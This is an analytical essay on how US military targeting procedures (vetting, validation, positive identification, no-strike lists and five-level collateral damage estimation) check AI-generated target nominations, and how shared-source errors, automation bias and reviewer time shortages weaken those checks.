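# Staged checks before acting on AI judgments: what military targeting teaches

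## How a machine's judgment reaches a decision to act

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, setting priorities among the choices, and matching a response to each. The information behind those choices is nearly always incomplete, and a mistake can kill people who had no part in the fighting, so armed forces have written procedures that a proposed target must pass through before anyone may attack it. In recent years software has supplied a growing share of what enters these procedures, from labels on satellite images to whole lists of suggested targets. Each of these outputs is an AI-generated judgment, meaning a classification, nomination, ranking or recommendation that a person or another system may act on. Police forces, hospitals and companies that run AI agents must also decide how much checking a machine's output needs before it has consequences, and who has the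 time to do it.

### From a satellite picture to a rocket launcher

On a summer evening in 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were at a command post in North Carolina, studying satellite pictures that a program had just scanned for possible targets. The program proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, the soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), OODA Loop's summary of a Bloomberg report, describes the event. Maven is the US military's AI programme for analysing imagery and other data, and it led to the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built.

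AI can be used at several points between taking an image and firing a weapon. The first is detection, where an image model labels a patch of pixels as a tank. The label identifies only the type of object. In North Carolina the label was right but the vehicle was out of service, so in a real war the detection could have wasted a rocket. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates three questions that are easily confused: whether a class of people or objects is a lawful target at all, whether this person or object belongs to the class, and where the person or object is. A mistake on any one of them can put civilians under attack, even if the other two are answered carefully.

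Software can also summarise the evidence. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe a product from the company Primer that, according to its marketing, filters intercepted audio, translates the speech and condenses it into bullet points. They note that a poorly trained system might flag a harmless local expression as suspect. An officer who reads only the bullet points is unlikely to notice the mistake.

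A nomination goes further, because it proposes the object for attack. Wood and colleagues find this use more troubling because it lets people hand over the most important part of the decision, though they add that a system that only processes intelligence can make the same mistakes. Ranking may be no less serious. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the American doctrine on targeting, describes draft lists that hold more targets than the available forces can attack, with a cut line marking how far down the list those forces will probably get. Software that moves a target across that line changes whether it is likely to be attacked, without labelling anything.

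Finally, software can carry the decision out. Once a human approves, the Maven Smart System automatically passes target data and firing orders to artillery units, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain in *Beyond Targeting* (2026). An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no human intervention. Its misidentifications therefore cause harm directly, whereas those of a decision-support system cause harm only if a user acts on them, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025).

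That interval has become very short. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an early exercise in which an algorithm found an inflatable tank and the system took 743 minutes to pass the data digitally to a Marine missile unit. After some years of tinkering, the transfer took less than a minute. These figures measure the time needed to move data between systems and don't imply that a person can judge the data any faster.

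### What counts as a check

Staged verification is a series of checks, each of which a case must pass before the next step or before action. In American targeting, the series can include vetting (is the intelligence behind the proposed target accurate?), validation (does the target comply with the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement?) and positive identification (is the object what people believe it to be?). Some conditions are stop rules, which end the process if the case fails them, regardless of how it would do on later checks. For example, a hospital on the no-strike list stays off limits, however useful destroying it might seem, unless someone formally changes its status. Escalation means passing a decision to a higher authority because its estimated risk exceeds a set limit.

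Soldiers and engineers use the word "validation" differently, which causes confusion when they talk to each other. In software, it usually means testing whether a system does the job its users need, based on its performance over many cases. In targeting, it means reviewing one proposed target. A detector can pass the engineers' tests with an excellent score and still propose a building that no lawyer would approve as a target. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) uses the targeting sense when it lists validating targets among the tasks that AI tools now assist, which makes the claim much more serious than if it referred to software testing.

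An independent check does not rely on the source, record or reasoning it is meant to test. Wolf describes two ways a human operator might catch a machine's error. The operator can go back over data the machine used and ask, roughly, whether the result looks right, or can bring in a feature the machine has not used. Only the second check is independent. Going back over the data may expose a mistake in the machine's reasoning, but if the data are wrong, the operator will probably repeat the machine's error. New evidence avoids that weakness, but it takes time and helps only if it separates right cases from wrong ones, so a feature that nearly everyone shares will catch almost no errors.

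A shared-source error is a mistake that passes several checks because they all rely on the same faulty source. Out-of-date lists can cause such errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that American planners have done much of the work on air targets in spreadsheets and slides, with different commands holding different copies. If new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, planners with an old copy may attack it anyway. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a single, continuously updated database, which would eliminate old copies. But every command would then see the same wrong entry, so agreement between two commands would no longer be evidence that the entry is correct.

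A decoy, like a faulty record, can cause the same error in several checks. Quéguiner (2006) recalls in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that Yugoslav forces set out decoys during NATO's bombing in 1999. A good decoy can look real in satellite images, in drone footage and to a pilot. In the Army's exercise, the algorithm picked out the inflatable tank, which stood in for a real target but would have been a decoy in war.

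Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other available evidence, also undermines checks because the reviewer has the means to find the error but does not use them. Experiments have measured the effect in several settings. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant in which officers stop double-checking because they assume the system already cross-checks everything.

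### The arithmetic of successive checks

An invented example shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a system produces 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and each nomination goes through three checks that each catch 80% of the errors reaching them. If the checks are independent, the number of errors that survive is

100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8,

or about one. More generally, *n* independent checks that each catch a share *c* of errors let through a fraction (1 − *c*)ⁿ, which shrinks very quickly. This is the attraction of staged verification: three mediocre checks do the work of one that is 99.2% reliable.

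Now suppose that half of the errors come from a record that all three checks use, such as a database that lists a clinic as a barracks. None of the checks can catch those 50, because each one compares the nomination with that record, and the two match. The checks work as before on the other 50.

| | Errors left, independent checks | Errors left, half in a shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 100 |
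| After one check | 20 | 60 |
| After two checks | 4 | 52 |
| After three checks | 0.8 | 50.4 |

A fourth check of the same kind would bring the right-hand figure from 50.4 to just under 50.1. A fourth check that did not use the record, and caught 80% of errors by other means, would bring it to about 10. What an extra check looks at therefore matters more than its catch rate. Someone who tested the three checks only on errors outside the record would measure an 80% catch rate for each, multiply the miss rates, and wrongly report that fewer than one error in a hundred gets through.

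Real checks fall between the two columns. Two analysts may use different images but still share a training course, a deadline or a mistaken belief about the neighbourhood. Multiplying their success rates gives the best case, which people often quote as the expected case.

### The arithmetic of reviewer time

Checks also take time. Suppose a proper review takes thirty minutes and there are 1,000 cases, which makes 500 hours of work. Ten reviewers working one eight-hour day have 80 hours, or 4.8 minutes per case. If they kept to thirty minutes, they would finish 160 cases and leave 840 unexamined. To have every case properly reviewed, their commander would need 63 reviewers for that day, or a little over six working days with the original ten. Three separate half-hour checks per case would take 1,500 hours.

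The two examples can be combined. Suppose that in 4.8 minutes a reviewer catches 40% of errors instead of 80%. Even three fully independent checks would then miss about 22 of 100 errors (100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), up from less than one. Halving the share of errors that each check catches multiplies the surviving errors by 27. The 40% is made up, and the true relation between minutes and errors will differ from task to task, but a decline in the quality of each check compounds across stages just as an improvement does.

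The United States credits AI tools with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in its 2026 campaign in Iran, according to Opinio Juris. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, as relayed by GZERO Media (2026), puts the Maven Smart System's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, the ten imaginary reviewers would have 58 seconds per case. Manson's figures describe what the system can process, not how many targets people approved or forces struck. She also reports that the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding, which seems hard to avoid unless the number of reviewers grows with the output. Staffing is falling instead, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a team of 20 with the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They warn that leaders may come to underestimate how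 many people, and how much time, the remaining judgments need.

### Unequal errors and the duty to take precautions

Checks reject good cases as well as bad ones. If each of the three checks above wrongly rejects 5% of the correct nominations that reach it, the attacker loses about 128 of the 900 real targets. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An attack on the wrong house does harm that nobody can undo. A missed target is often only a lost opportunity, which may come again, but a missile crew that escapes review may fire within the hour. Wolf illustrates the trade-off with a hypothetical profile so strict that 99% of the people who fit it are real targets, but only half of the real targets fit it. Loosening the profile finds more fighters but also selects more civilians. Technical analysis alone cannot settle how strict to be, and Schmitt and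 Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that the law sets one fixed threshold of certainty for every attack.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military. They must also choose means and methods of attack with feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and must refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. Quéguiner reads the duty to verify as a duty of diligence, which an attacker can meet and still be mistaken. An attacker who is in doubt must still get more information first, and a bombing raid on mere suspicion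 breaks the law. For targets that appear suddenly, Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis based on criteria fixed in advance, as long as it leaves room for real precautions.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol. Robert Lawless explains in the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Legal Obligation to Take Precautions to Minimize Civilian Harm* (2022) that it still accepts a duty to take feasible precautions under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. Like many states that did ratify, including Britain, France and Germany, the United States takes "feasible" to mean what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Lawless includes among those considerations the time and money a precaution takes and the risk it poses to friendly troops.

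Lack of time is therefore a legitimate reason for checking less, but the dispute is over whether this holds when an army causes the shortage itself. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. The standard definition does not settle the matter, since "circumstances" could include a staffing level that the army chose. Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument, at least for attacks planned ahead. The ten reviewers in the example have 4.8 minutes per case because somebody decided how many nominations to generate and how many people to assign, and the enemy forced neither choice. The enemy does limit the time available when its missile crew is about to fire.

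Wolf looks for precautions that do not depend on how much time the reviewer has, such as choosing better features or setting a stricter cut-off, which an army can do before the system produces its first nomination. How much precaution the law requires depends on the error rate. A measure that halves the share of wrong nominations is worth a long delay when two in ten are wrong, but perhaps not when one in a hundred is. An army that has never measured the error rate cannot weigh the benefit against the delay, so Wolf puts measuring it first among the precautions in choosing features.

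## How the US military develops and validates a target

Before an American commander attacks a target planned in advance, the proposal passes through several offices, which record most of their decisions in one file. Three Joint Chiefs of Staff documents describe this process. *Target Development Standards* (May 2016) covers the file and the reviews of it. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (December 2015) covers protected places and positive identification. *Joint Publication 3-60* (September 2018) is the main text on who advises and who approves.

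The two instructions replaced versions from 2014 and 2012, and the 2018 doctrine replaced one from 2013. The Joint Staff wrote both instructions for official use, not publication, so later restricted versions may differ in detail from what follows. The target instruction became public in 2016. It binds the Defense Department and the armed services but not the CIA's lethal operations, as Aftergood (2016) notes in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*.

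### Building the target folder

Once a commander has set objectives, analysts start with the enemy as a whole. They divide its forces and supporting industries into systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and look for the parts that each system depends on. The Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains American targeting staff, tells its students to begin this analysis well before operations and to use any available peacetime material. Starting early is sensible because the analysis is slow, but it means that a wartime target list may rest on records that are years old.

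A target has to be specific. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognise five types: facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual entities such as websites. A terrorist network is an adversary and too broad to be a target, but a front company that ships weapons for it can be one. Any service, agency or combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a function) can nominate a target. Staff then open an electronic folder and complete it in three stages.

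| Stage | What the folder must gain | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Name, unique identifier, location, function | Staff can track the nomination |
| Intermediate | Distinguishing features, what the target does for the enemy and why it matters, expected effect of an attack, critical parts, sources, known civilian and intelligence concerns | The target can go to vetting and validation |
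| Advanced | The detail needed to plan an attack, including an estimate of harm to civilians | Commanders can nominate the target for attack |

The later reviews depend mostly on the intermediate stage. Staff must describe the activities that make a place useful to the enemy and say if it also serves civilians. They must predict what the enemy would lose in an attack, how quickly it would recover and how it might react. They must also document their sources and include drone video and other raw reporting that the main database cannot hold, so that reviewers can examine the evidence as well as the conclusion. The Joint Chiefs want a record that lets someone else retrace how analysts found and chose the target. A machine's nomination would not easily meet this standard, because an image model's confidence score does not provide such a record.

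Analysts grade their confidence in each entry on the form. If they forget, the software defaults to "Truth Cannot Be Judged", so a missing grade counts as doubt. For civilian concerns, however, staff can write that they have identified none at this time, and the folder is then complete enough to go forward. A reviewer can't tell from that entry alone whether somebody searched carefully and found nothing or nobody searched very hard.

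Each command then has staff independently review the nomination for quality. They return it to the nominator or developer with detailed reasons if it falls short; otherwise it becomes a candidate target. Reviewers check whether the folder meets the standard and documents its claims properly, so a well-documented mistake can get through.

The Joint Chiefs warn that poor work on a folder can lead forces to misidentify a target, choose the wrong one or misjudge the results of an attack. They add, in bold type, that in extreme cases a failure of due diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies". The passage does not mention civilian deaths, though Aftergood put them first when reporting on it. The Joint Chiefs recommend rigour and close adherence to their instruction, which should help when staff have skipped a step but won't help much if they followed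 every step using a bad source.

### Vetting

Intelligence agencies vet the target. The command that wants the target sends the folder to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and may invite others. Each agency checks nine elements of the folder against its own reporting, including location, function, significance and sources. It can then concur, concur with comments, "nonconcur" with reasons, or abstain. Nobody may change the intelligence in the folder while the agencies are voting.

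The rules on abstaining are the best part of the design. An agency with no expertise or intelligence of its own on the target must abstain and explain why, rather than go along with the others. If an agency never answers, the command must not record an abstention and must tell the officer responsible for validation that the vote is missing. Without these rules, four concurring votes could easily rest on one agency's evidence. Even with them, agencies may rely on separate reports that come from the same informant. The vetting rules also set no minimum number of concurring votes, so a target could have the support of only one agency, with three abstaining.

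Vetting informs the commander's decision, but a vote against the target does not stop the process. Commanders may skip vetting, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against it and warn that doing so may significantly increase the commander's risk. They recommend vetting especially for targets in cities, targets with complicated functions and places that civilians also use. Units and equipment that are plainly military don't need it. Every other candidate goes on to validation whether or not anyone has vetted it.

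Vetting is also slow. Agencies normally have ten working days to respond, and a session should cover about 20 targets. A command can ask for an answer within 48 hours, but it must give a specific reason, such as an imminent attack, rather than just cite "operational necessity". The Joint Chiefs say the limits exist because the agencies can vet only so many targets.

That capacity looks very small compared with the output credited to AI tools in the Iran campaign. At 20 targets per session, 1,000 targets a day would require 50 new sessions daily. With ten working days for each, about 500 sessions would be open at once, or about 100 if every request were urgent. The exemption for plainly military targets would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot, but it would not cover buildings whose use is in doubt, which most need vetting.

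### Validation

Operations staff and lawyers then use the folder and any votes and comments from vetting to judge whether an attack would be lawful and useful. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the joint force commander (the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation) decides. The commander may delegate the decision to a general or admiral, typically the director of operations. If the candidate is rejected, the staff remove it from all target lists for that plan. In some cases they put it on the no-strike list instead.

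The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep vetting separate from validation. In vetting, the agencies vote on whether the folder describes the target correctly, and they must leave any objection to attacking it for validation. This stops an analyst who thinks an attack unwise from blocking it by disputing true facts. It also stops a commander who badly wants the attack from recording a favourable vote on the intelligence, although the commander can skip vetting.

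If a target folder describes a warehouse as a rocket store but the building holds fertiliser, vetting may catch the mistake, provided at least one agency knows something about the contents. Validation probably won't, because the lawyer has to decide whether a rocket store is a lawful target, which it is, and has no separate way of finding out what is inside.

If the warehouse contains rockets, the agencies should concur because the description is correct, even if the commander's plan no longer requires destroying them or an attack would violate the rules of engagement. Validation has to catch both of those problems.

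Now suppose the warehouse did hold rockets until a clothing manufacturer moved in last year, and all the agencies' reporting predates the move. The agencies concur, the lawyer approves, and both reviews have worked as designed. This is a shared-source error, and someone who visited the building recently might expose it.

### Target lists and approval

A validated target goes on the joint target list if there are no restrictions on attacking it, and on the restricted target list if there are. For each restriction, staff record what it forbids, who imposed it and why, how long it lasts and who may lift it. An intelligence agency might want a radio station left alone because it learns a great deal from the station's transmissions. A restriction can amount to a complete ban, but the target is still lawful. The no-strike list, by contrast, contains places that the law or the rules of engagement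 protect.

The commanders of the air, land and sea forces choose targets from the two target lists, neither of which authorises an attack. A board combines and ranks their choices, and the joint force commander approves the resulting list or delegates approval to a subordinate joint commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat this as a second validation. A target on either of the first two lists is valid for planning, but it must be on the final list to be valid for engagement. This lets planners prepare for targets that they could not attack under present conditions, and leave questions about those conditions until the answers will be current. By then the staff should also have estimated the harm to civilians, using up to five levels of analysis.

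Approval can expire because each command limits how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. Once a target passes the limit, the staff must notify the validating officer and take the target off the list, and they should vet and validate it again before putting it back. Before the limit, the Joint Chiefs call for new vetting only if somebody has observed a significant change in what the target does. The clothing manufacturer's arrival would therefore have triggered a new vote only if an analyst had already noticed it, and the vote would then have been much less necessary.

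In peacetime, commands should review the target lists attached to a war plan at least every three years and revalidate maps and annotated images of targets every five. In a crisis, when staff have the least time to spare, commands must revalidate all the relevant images as quickly as possible before operations begin.

NATO's doctrine also uses a six-phase cycle, with target development as the second phase. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American commanders in a NATO or coalition force should follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified, and other multinational doctrine where it applies and is consistent with American law. Member states can attach reservations to allied doctrine, including on when identification must take place, so two contingents under one commander may follow different rules. Allies can check only the American intelligence that disclosure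 officers allow them to see.

### Positive identification

Positive identification can be based on what an observer sees, signals the object gives off, its response to an electronic friend-or-foe query or, for a person, biometric data. Combatant commands set the identification procedures. Forces must identify the target while developing it and again before attacking, because it may have moved or changed in between, or a crew may have found the wrong object.

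The Joint Chiefs of Staff want five questions answered before any attack, and the first is whether anyone has positively identified the target. Positive identification is also the first step in estimating civilian harm, and the estimate stops without it. The estimate also stops a few steps later if nobody has confirmed that the target is a valid military one.

It makes sense to put identification first. The Joint Chiefs note in a footnote, without giving figures, that feedback from operations attributes most incidents of collateral damage to misidentified targets. If that is right, most of the harm comes from errors that later calculations cannot correct, because even a careful estimate of the danger to neighbouring houses does little to protect people inside a wrongly identified building.

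The stop rule will catch a missing identification, but it will catch a wrong one only if the analyst who estimates civilian harm happens to look at the evidence again. Under the 2015 instruction, identifying the target is mainly someone else's job, and the analyst should confirm that it has been done.

Identification is also much more informative for some targets than for others. Anyone who recognises a tank knows what it is for, but a crew can match a warehouse perfectly to its photograph without learning what it contains. For most buildings, the second identification shows that the attackers have found the place described in the folder. It cannot confirm the description, although the crew may see something that contradicts it, such as children in the yard.

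### The no-strike list

The no-strike list identifies what forces must protect. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps, embassies and dams whose destruction would flood civilian areas. A second category covers homes, markets, power stations and other civilian facilities.

Anyone involved in an operation can propose an entry for the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require military commands and intelligence agencies to report protected places, and ask coalition partners and civilian departments such as the State Department to help. The combatant command for the region verifies each proposed entry. If the entry is a facility, the intelligence organisation responsible for that kind of record must then approve it, supervised by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which checks for inaccurate coordinates, duplicate identification numbers, mismatched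 names and wrong function codes. The regional commander approves the list as a whole.

Adding a place to the no-strike list is deliberately easier than removing one. A command may add a place before anyone has verified it, so that it is protected while staff check the details. To remove one, the regional commander or an authorised deputy must decide that it has lost its protection, usually because the enemy is using it for military purposes, and staff must document the time and the reason. Staff must record the place's new function and move it to a target list before anyone attacks it. For hospitals, the Geneva Conventions also require a warning, with a reasonable time to comply where appropriate.

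Two exceptions let forces attack a place without first changing the lists. One applies when intelligence confirms military use and the need to strike is urgent, and the other when troops are taking fire from the place. An army probably couldn't do without the second. The first depends more on the intelligence being right, because the skipped paperwork is also a chance for someone to notice a mistake.

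In all other cases, the list bars attacks on anything it names. Staff must compare it with the target lists whenever any of these lists changes, and check every target against the latest version before an attack. This can protect a hospital that nobody planning the attack knows about, but only if the list has an entry with its correct location and function.

Those entries are kept in the Modernized Integrated Database, the national store of general military intelligence, which the Defense Intelligence Agency manages. Staff can draft the list by searching the database for the codes for protected functions, such as 43410 for a hospital. If someone has coded a hospital as a barracks, the search will miss it.

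The same database also contains the target lists and much of the information in the folders, so comparing the no-strike list with the target lists largely means comparing the database with itself. This is still useful because it will reveal a site that one office has listed as protected and another as a target. But it cannot reveal a school recorded only as a military building, which is why a missed record matters so much in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

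The list can be incomplete even when everyone follows the rules. When target development turns up a protected facility that may need a record, staff have up to 30 days after vetting to nominate it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also accept that some protected places, such as residential areas, will not justify a record of their own. Analysts who estimate civilian harm must therefore search any available images for protected places missing from the list. This is the closest thing to an independent check on the list, but it works only if the images are recent and the building's use is visible from above.

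Entries can also be removed from the no-strike list. When a protected place, such as a school occupied by soldiers, becomes a lawful target, its protected record at first stays in the database beside a new military one. If the place shows no sign of returning to its original use after 12 months, the Joint Chiefs advise commands to have the protected record removed. Analysts should keep reviewing the place after that. If they don't, and the soldiers leave and the pupils return, a search of the no-strike list won't find any record that would prevent an attack on the school.

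## How collateral damage is estimated in five levels

Once staff have identified a target and checked it against the no-strike list, trained analysts estimate the harm an attack would do to the people and buildings around it. Commanders need this estimate to apply the legal rule against excessive harm to civilians.

The most detailed public account of the method is in the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that also contains the no-strike rules. Restricted versions have replaced it, most recently CJCSI 3160.01E of July 2024, the edition listed in the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). The school still teaches five levels with the same names, though the details may have changed.

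### Five questions and five levels

The five questions that the Joint Chiefs want answered before any attack sum up the method:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties are likely?
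5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

To answer them, an analyst works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst marks out a zone around the target where the risk to civilians would be unacceptable, then looks for anything civilian inside it. If the zone is clear, the result is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, which requires more detail and usually gives a smaller zone. A "low" result for a smaller zone holds only if the attackers use the kind of weapon and method that the analyst assumed.

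| Level | What the analyst adds | Limit for a "low" result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Identification, legal validity, civilian uses, hazards, and everything near the target | Under 10% probability of a serious wound |
| 2. General | A broad class of weapon | Same |
| 3. Weaponeering | A particular weapon and means of delivery | Same |
| 4. Refined | The construction of neighbouring buildings | Under 1% fractional structural damage |
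| 5. Casualty | The number of people likely to be hurt | Estimate no higher than the casualty threshold |

The restrictions can make an attack less likely to succeed or more dangerous for the crew. The Joint Chiefs therefore present the levels as a way to balance risks to the mission, friendly forces and civilians.

A target rated "low" at level 1 skips the other four levels, whereas in most staged verification a case that passes one check goes on to the next. This saves the detailed work for the dangerous cases, and it is reasonably safe because the level 1 zone is wide enough for nearly any conventional weapon. But if the analyst overlooks a clinic at level 1 and finds nothing else of concern, no later check will be done that could catch the mistake. The Joint Chiefs call level 1 the most important and complex step.

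Some targets must go to level 5 however empty their surroundings look. These include places that civilians also use, places where the enemy holds human shields, and targets that could release toxic chemicals or flood a valley. Specialist agencies model the chemical and flood hazards and supply their own casualty figures.

People can still be hurt when the result is "low". The 10% limit applies to a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform on open ground, and a serious wound is one that needs treatment at a medical facility. If 20 people stood just outside the zone and each had a 9% risk, about two would probably be seriously wounded, and the result would still be "low". The limit also does not account for children, who may be more vulnerable than a soldier.

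Level 4 is based on the assumption that civilians are indoors, where they are hurt mainly when buildings collapse. The Joint Chiefs describe its limit as less than 1% fractional structural damage in one passage and less than 1% probability of such damage in another. The first concerns the extent of damage and the second its likelihood, and a commander deciding how far to trust a "low" estimate would want to know which is meant. The Joint Chiefs also acknowledge that nobody has measured the effects of debris thrown by the blast, though operations have shown that it is a significant danger to civilians.

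Staff can easily lose these qualifications when they summarise the method for others. A slide in the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) shows only "no" under casualties for each of levels 1 to 4. Under the 2015 limits, "unlikely" would have been more accurate.

### Counting people at level 5

At level 5 the analyst uses a formula for each building or open space that the attack would affect:

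casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the total floor area multiplied by the share of it inside the danger zone, which analysts estimate in steps of 5%. They take population density, the number of people per 1,000 square feet, from a regional table with separate figures for schools, restaurants, apartments and other places by day, by night and during special events. The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the attack would probably kill or injure, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. Analysts generally use 1.0 for people outdoors or close to the impact, and 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer part of the zone reaches.

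Suppose a two-storey building measures 100 feet by 60, which gives 12,000 square feet of floor, and half of it lies in the outer part of the zone. The affected area is 6,000 square feet and the factor is 0.25. The calculation below uses invented densities of 10 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 1 by night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| People in the affected area | 6 × 10 = 60 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
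| Multiplied by 0.25 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Rounded up | 15 | 2 |
| Against a threshold of 5 | Above | Within |

The casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander must refer the decision to a higher authority. With a threshold of 5, the analyst would record the target as "5 low" and add the restriction "Night attack only". The commander could then approve a night attack without referring it, although the analyst expects it to kill or injure two civilians. With a threshold of 1, both estimates would exceed the threshold and the commander would have to refer the decision.

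The night-time permission depends heavily on one entry in the density table. At 1 person per 1,000 square feet, there should be six people in the affected area at night. If 21 were sleeping there, perhaps because relatives had fled from another district, the estimate would be 5.25, which rounds up to 6 and exceeds the threshold. The casualty factor matters just as much, because six people and a factor of 1.0 would also give an estimate of 6.

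War makes density tables unreliable because people flee some buildings and crowd into others. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that his colleagues took their numbers from old census figures. Commands may replace the table's figures with estimates based on watching a place, a practice called pattern-of-life analysis. The Joint Chiefs accept these estimates only while the observations behind them are current.

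### How analysts deal with doubt

Many of the rules are cautious. The specialists who compile the weapons tables round danger distances up. Analysts must count every structure, however small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable. When civilians also use a target, analysts count everyone inside as a civilian casualty unless intelligence supports a more specific estimate. If nobody knows whether human shields are there willingly, analysts treat them as protected. The Joint Staff briefing also lists buildings of unknown function among the places to protect.

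The rule for buildings of unknown construction is less cautious. At level 4, the analyst uses an average value for them, which is too low for the flimsiest houses. The Joint Chiefs say other assumptions in the table reduce the danger of misjudging a building, and they tell analysts to look for a reasonable match before choosing "unknown".

Analysts must also tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measure they rely on to reduce the harm, including the quality of their sources. The Joint Chiefs warn that an estimate is "perishable" and that nobody should present a level 5 figure as a precise casualty count. This warning is sensible, but the threshold works against it, because a commander who hears "between 1 and 12, probably 2" still has to compare a single number with the threshold of 5.

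The rule on old images became weaker between 2009 and 2015. The 2009 instruction required commands to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 instruction, an analyst without an image less than 90 days old must present the additional risk to the commander, who may go ahead. The newer rule is better in one respect, because the 180-day exception could reward people for not looking for changes. But it replaced a limit with a warning, and a busy commander can get used to warnings. Neither version offers much protection in a city under attack, where a school can become a shelter in an afternoon, because both allow an 80-day-old image without any warning.

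If the estimates for every available period exceed the threshold, the result is "5 high", and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated it. Escalation brings in someone with more authority and perhaps a wider view of the war, but it doesn't by itself add new evidence. If the density table is wrong, the Secretary receives the same wrong estimate as the commander. Escalation becomes an independent check only if the higher office asks for something new, such as another day of surveillance.

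### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list what the method does not cover. Analysts leave out pedestrians and passing cars unless they can predict them with reasonable certainty. They also leave out secondary explosions, which happen when an attack sets off ammunition or fuel, because nobody can predict them consistently. They assume that weapons will work as designed and that crews will deliver them as planned.

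Each omission is defensible, since an analyst who guessed at such things might do no better than chance. But nearly all the omissions make the estimate too low, because a passer-by or a hidden store of explosives can only add to the casualties. Rounding an estimate up from 1.5 to 2 is too small a correction if the analyst has left out a busload of passengers.

An American strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 targeted two Islamic State snipers who were firing from the second floor of a building at Iraqi troops within 65 metres. According to the documents and the Pentagon report that Defense Daily describes, one bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The planners did not make even an informal estimate of collateral damage, because the threat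 was immediate and earlier observation suggested that few civilians were likely to be inside. The officer who approved the strike did not know about the civilians. The investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

John Emery, a scholar who has written on these estimates, told Defense Daily that the United States had been negligent in killing the civilians because it failed to make a proper estimate and assumed away a high probability of harm. The Pentagon said the strike was lawful. A level 5 estimate might have led someone to ask who lived in the building, which alone could have justified the delay. But it would not have included the explosives, and using an ordinary population density for a house would probably have given a figure far below 100.

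The largest omission is the harm to people inside a misidentified target. The Joint Chiefs note in a footnote that misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents, yet the rest of the method is valid only if the target has been identified correctly. Analysts estimate the harm to neighbours, and they count a target's occupants only if civilians also use it or the enemy holds human shields there. If a supposed command post is really a family home, the estimate leaves out the family, who are in the greatest danger.

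Suppose a force carries out 100 attacks, all rated "low" at level 1, and harms no neighbours. In five of them, the building turns out to be a house, and each attack kills or injures the ten people inside. None of the estimates include those 50 casualties. The example also suggests a more favourable reading of the footnote, that misidentification may cause most of the remaining incidents partly because the method is good at protecting neighbours.

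The analyst works with a yes or no on identification, although it would be useful to know how sure the identifiers were. The 2009 Joint Staff briefing defined positive identification (PID) as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate target, without attaching a number. Identifications that are 99% and 80% likely to be right could both become a "yes" and lead to the same estimate. The same information is lost whenever software turns a confidence score into a label before passing it on. The wording of the question has also changed. The question in the briefing was "Can I PID the object I want to affect?" By 2015 it was whether identification had been established, which an analyst can answer by looking at a form.

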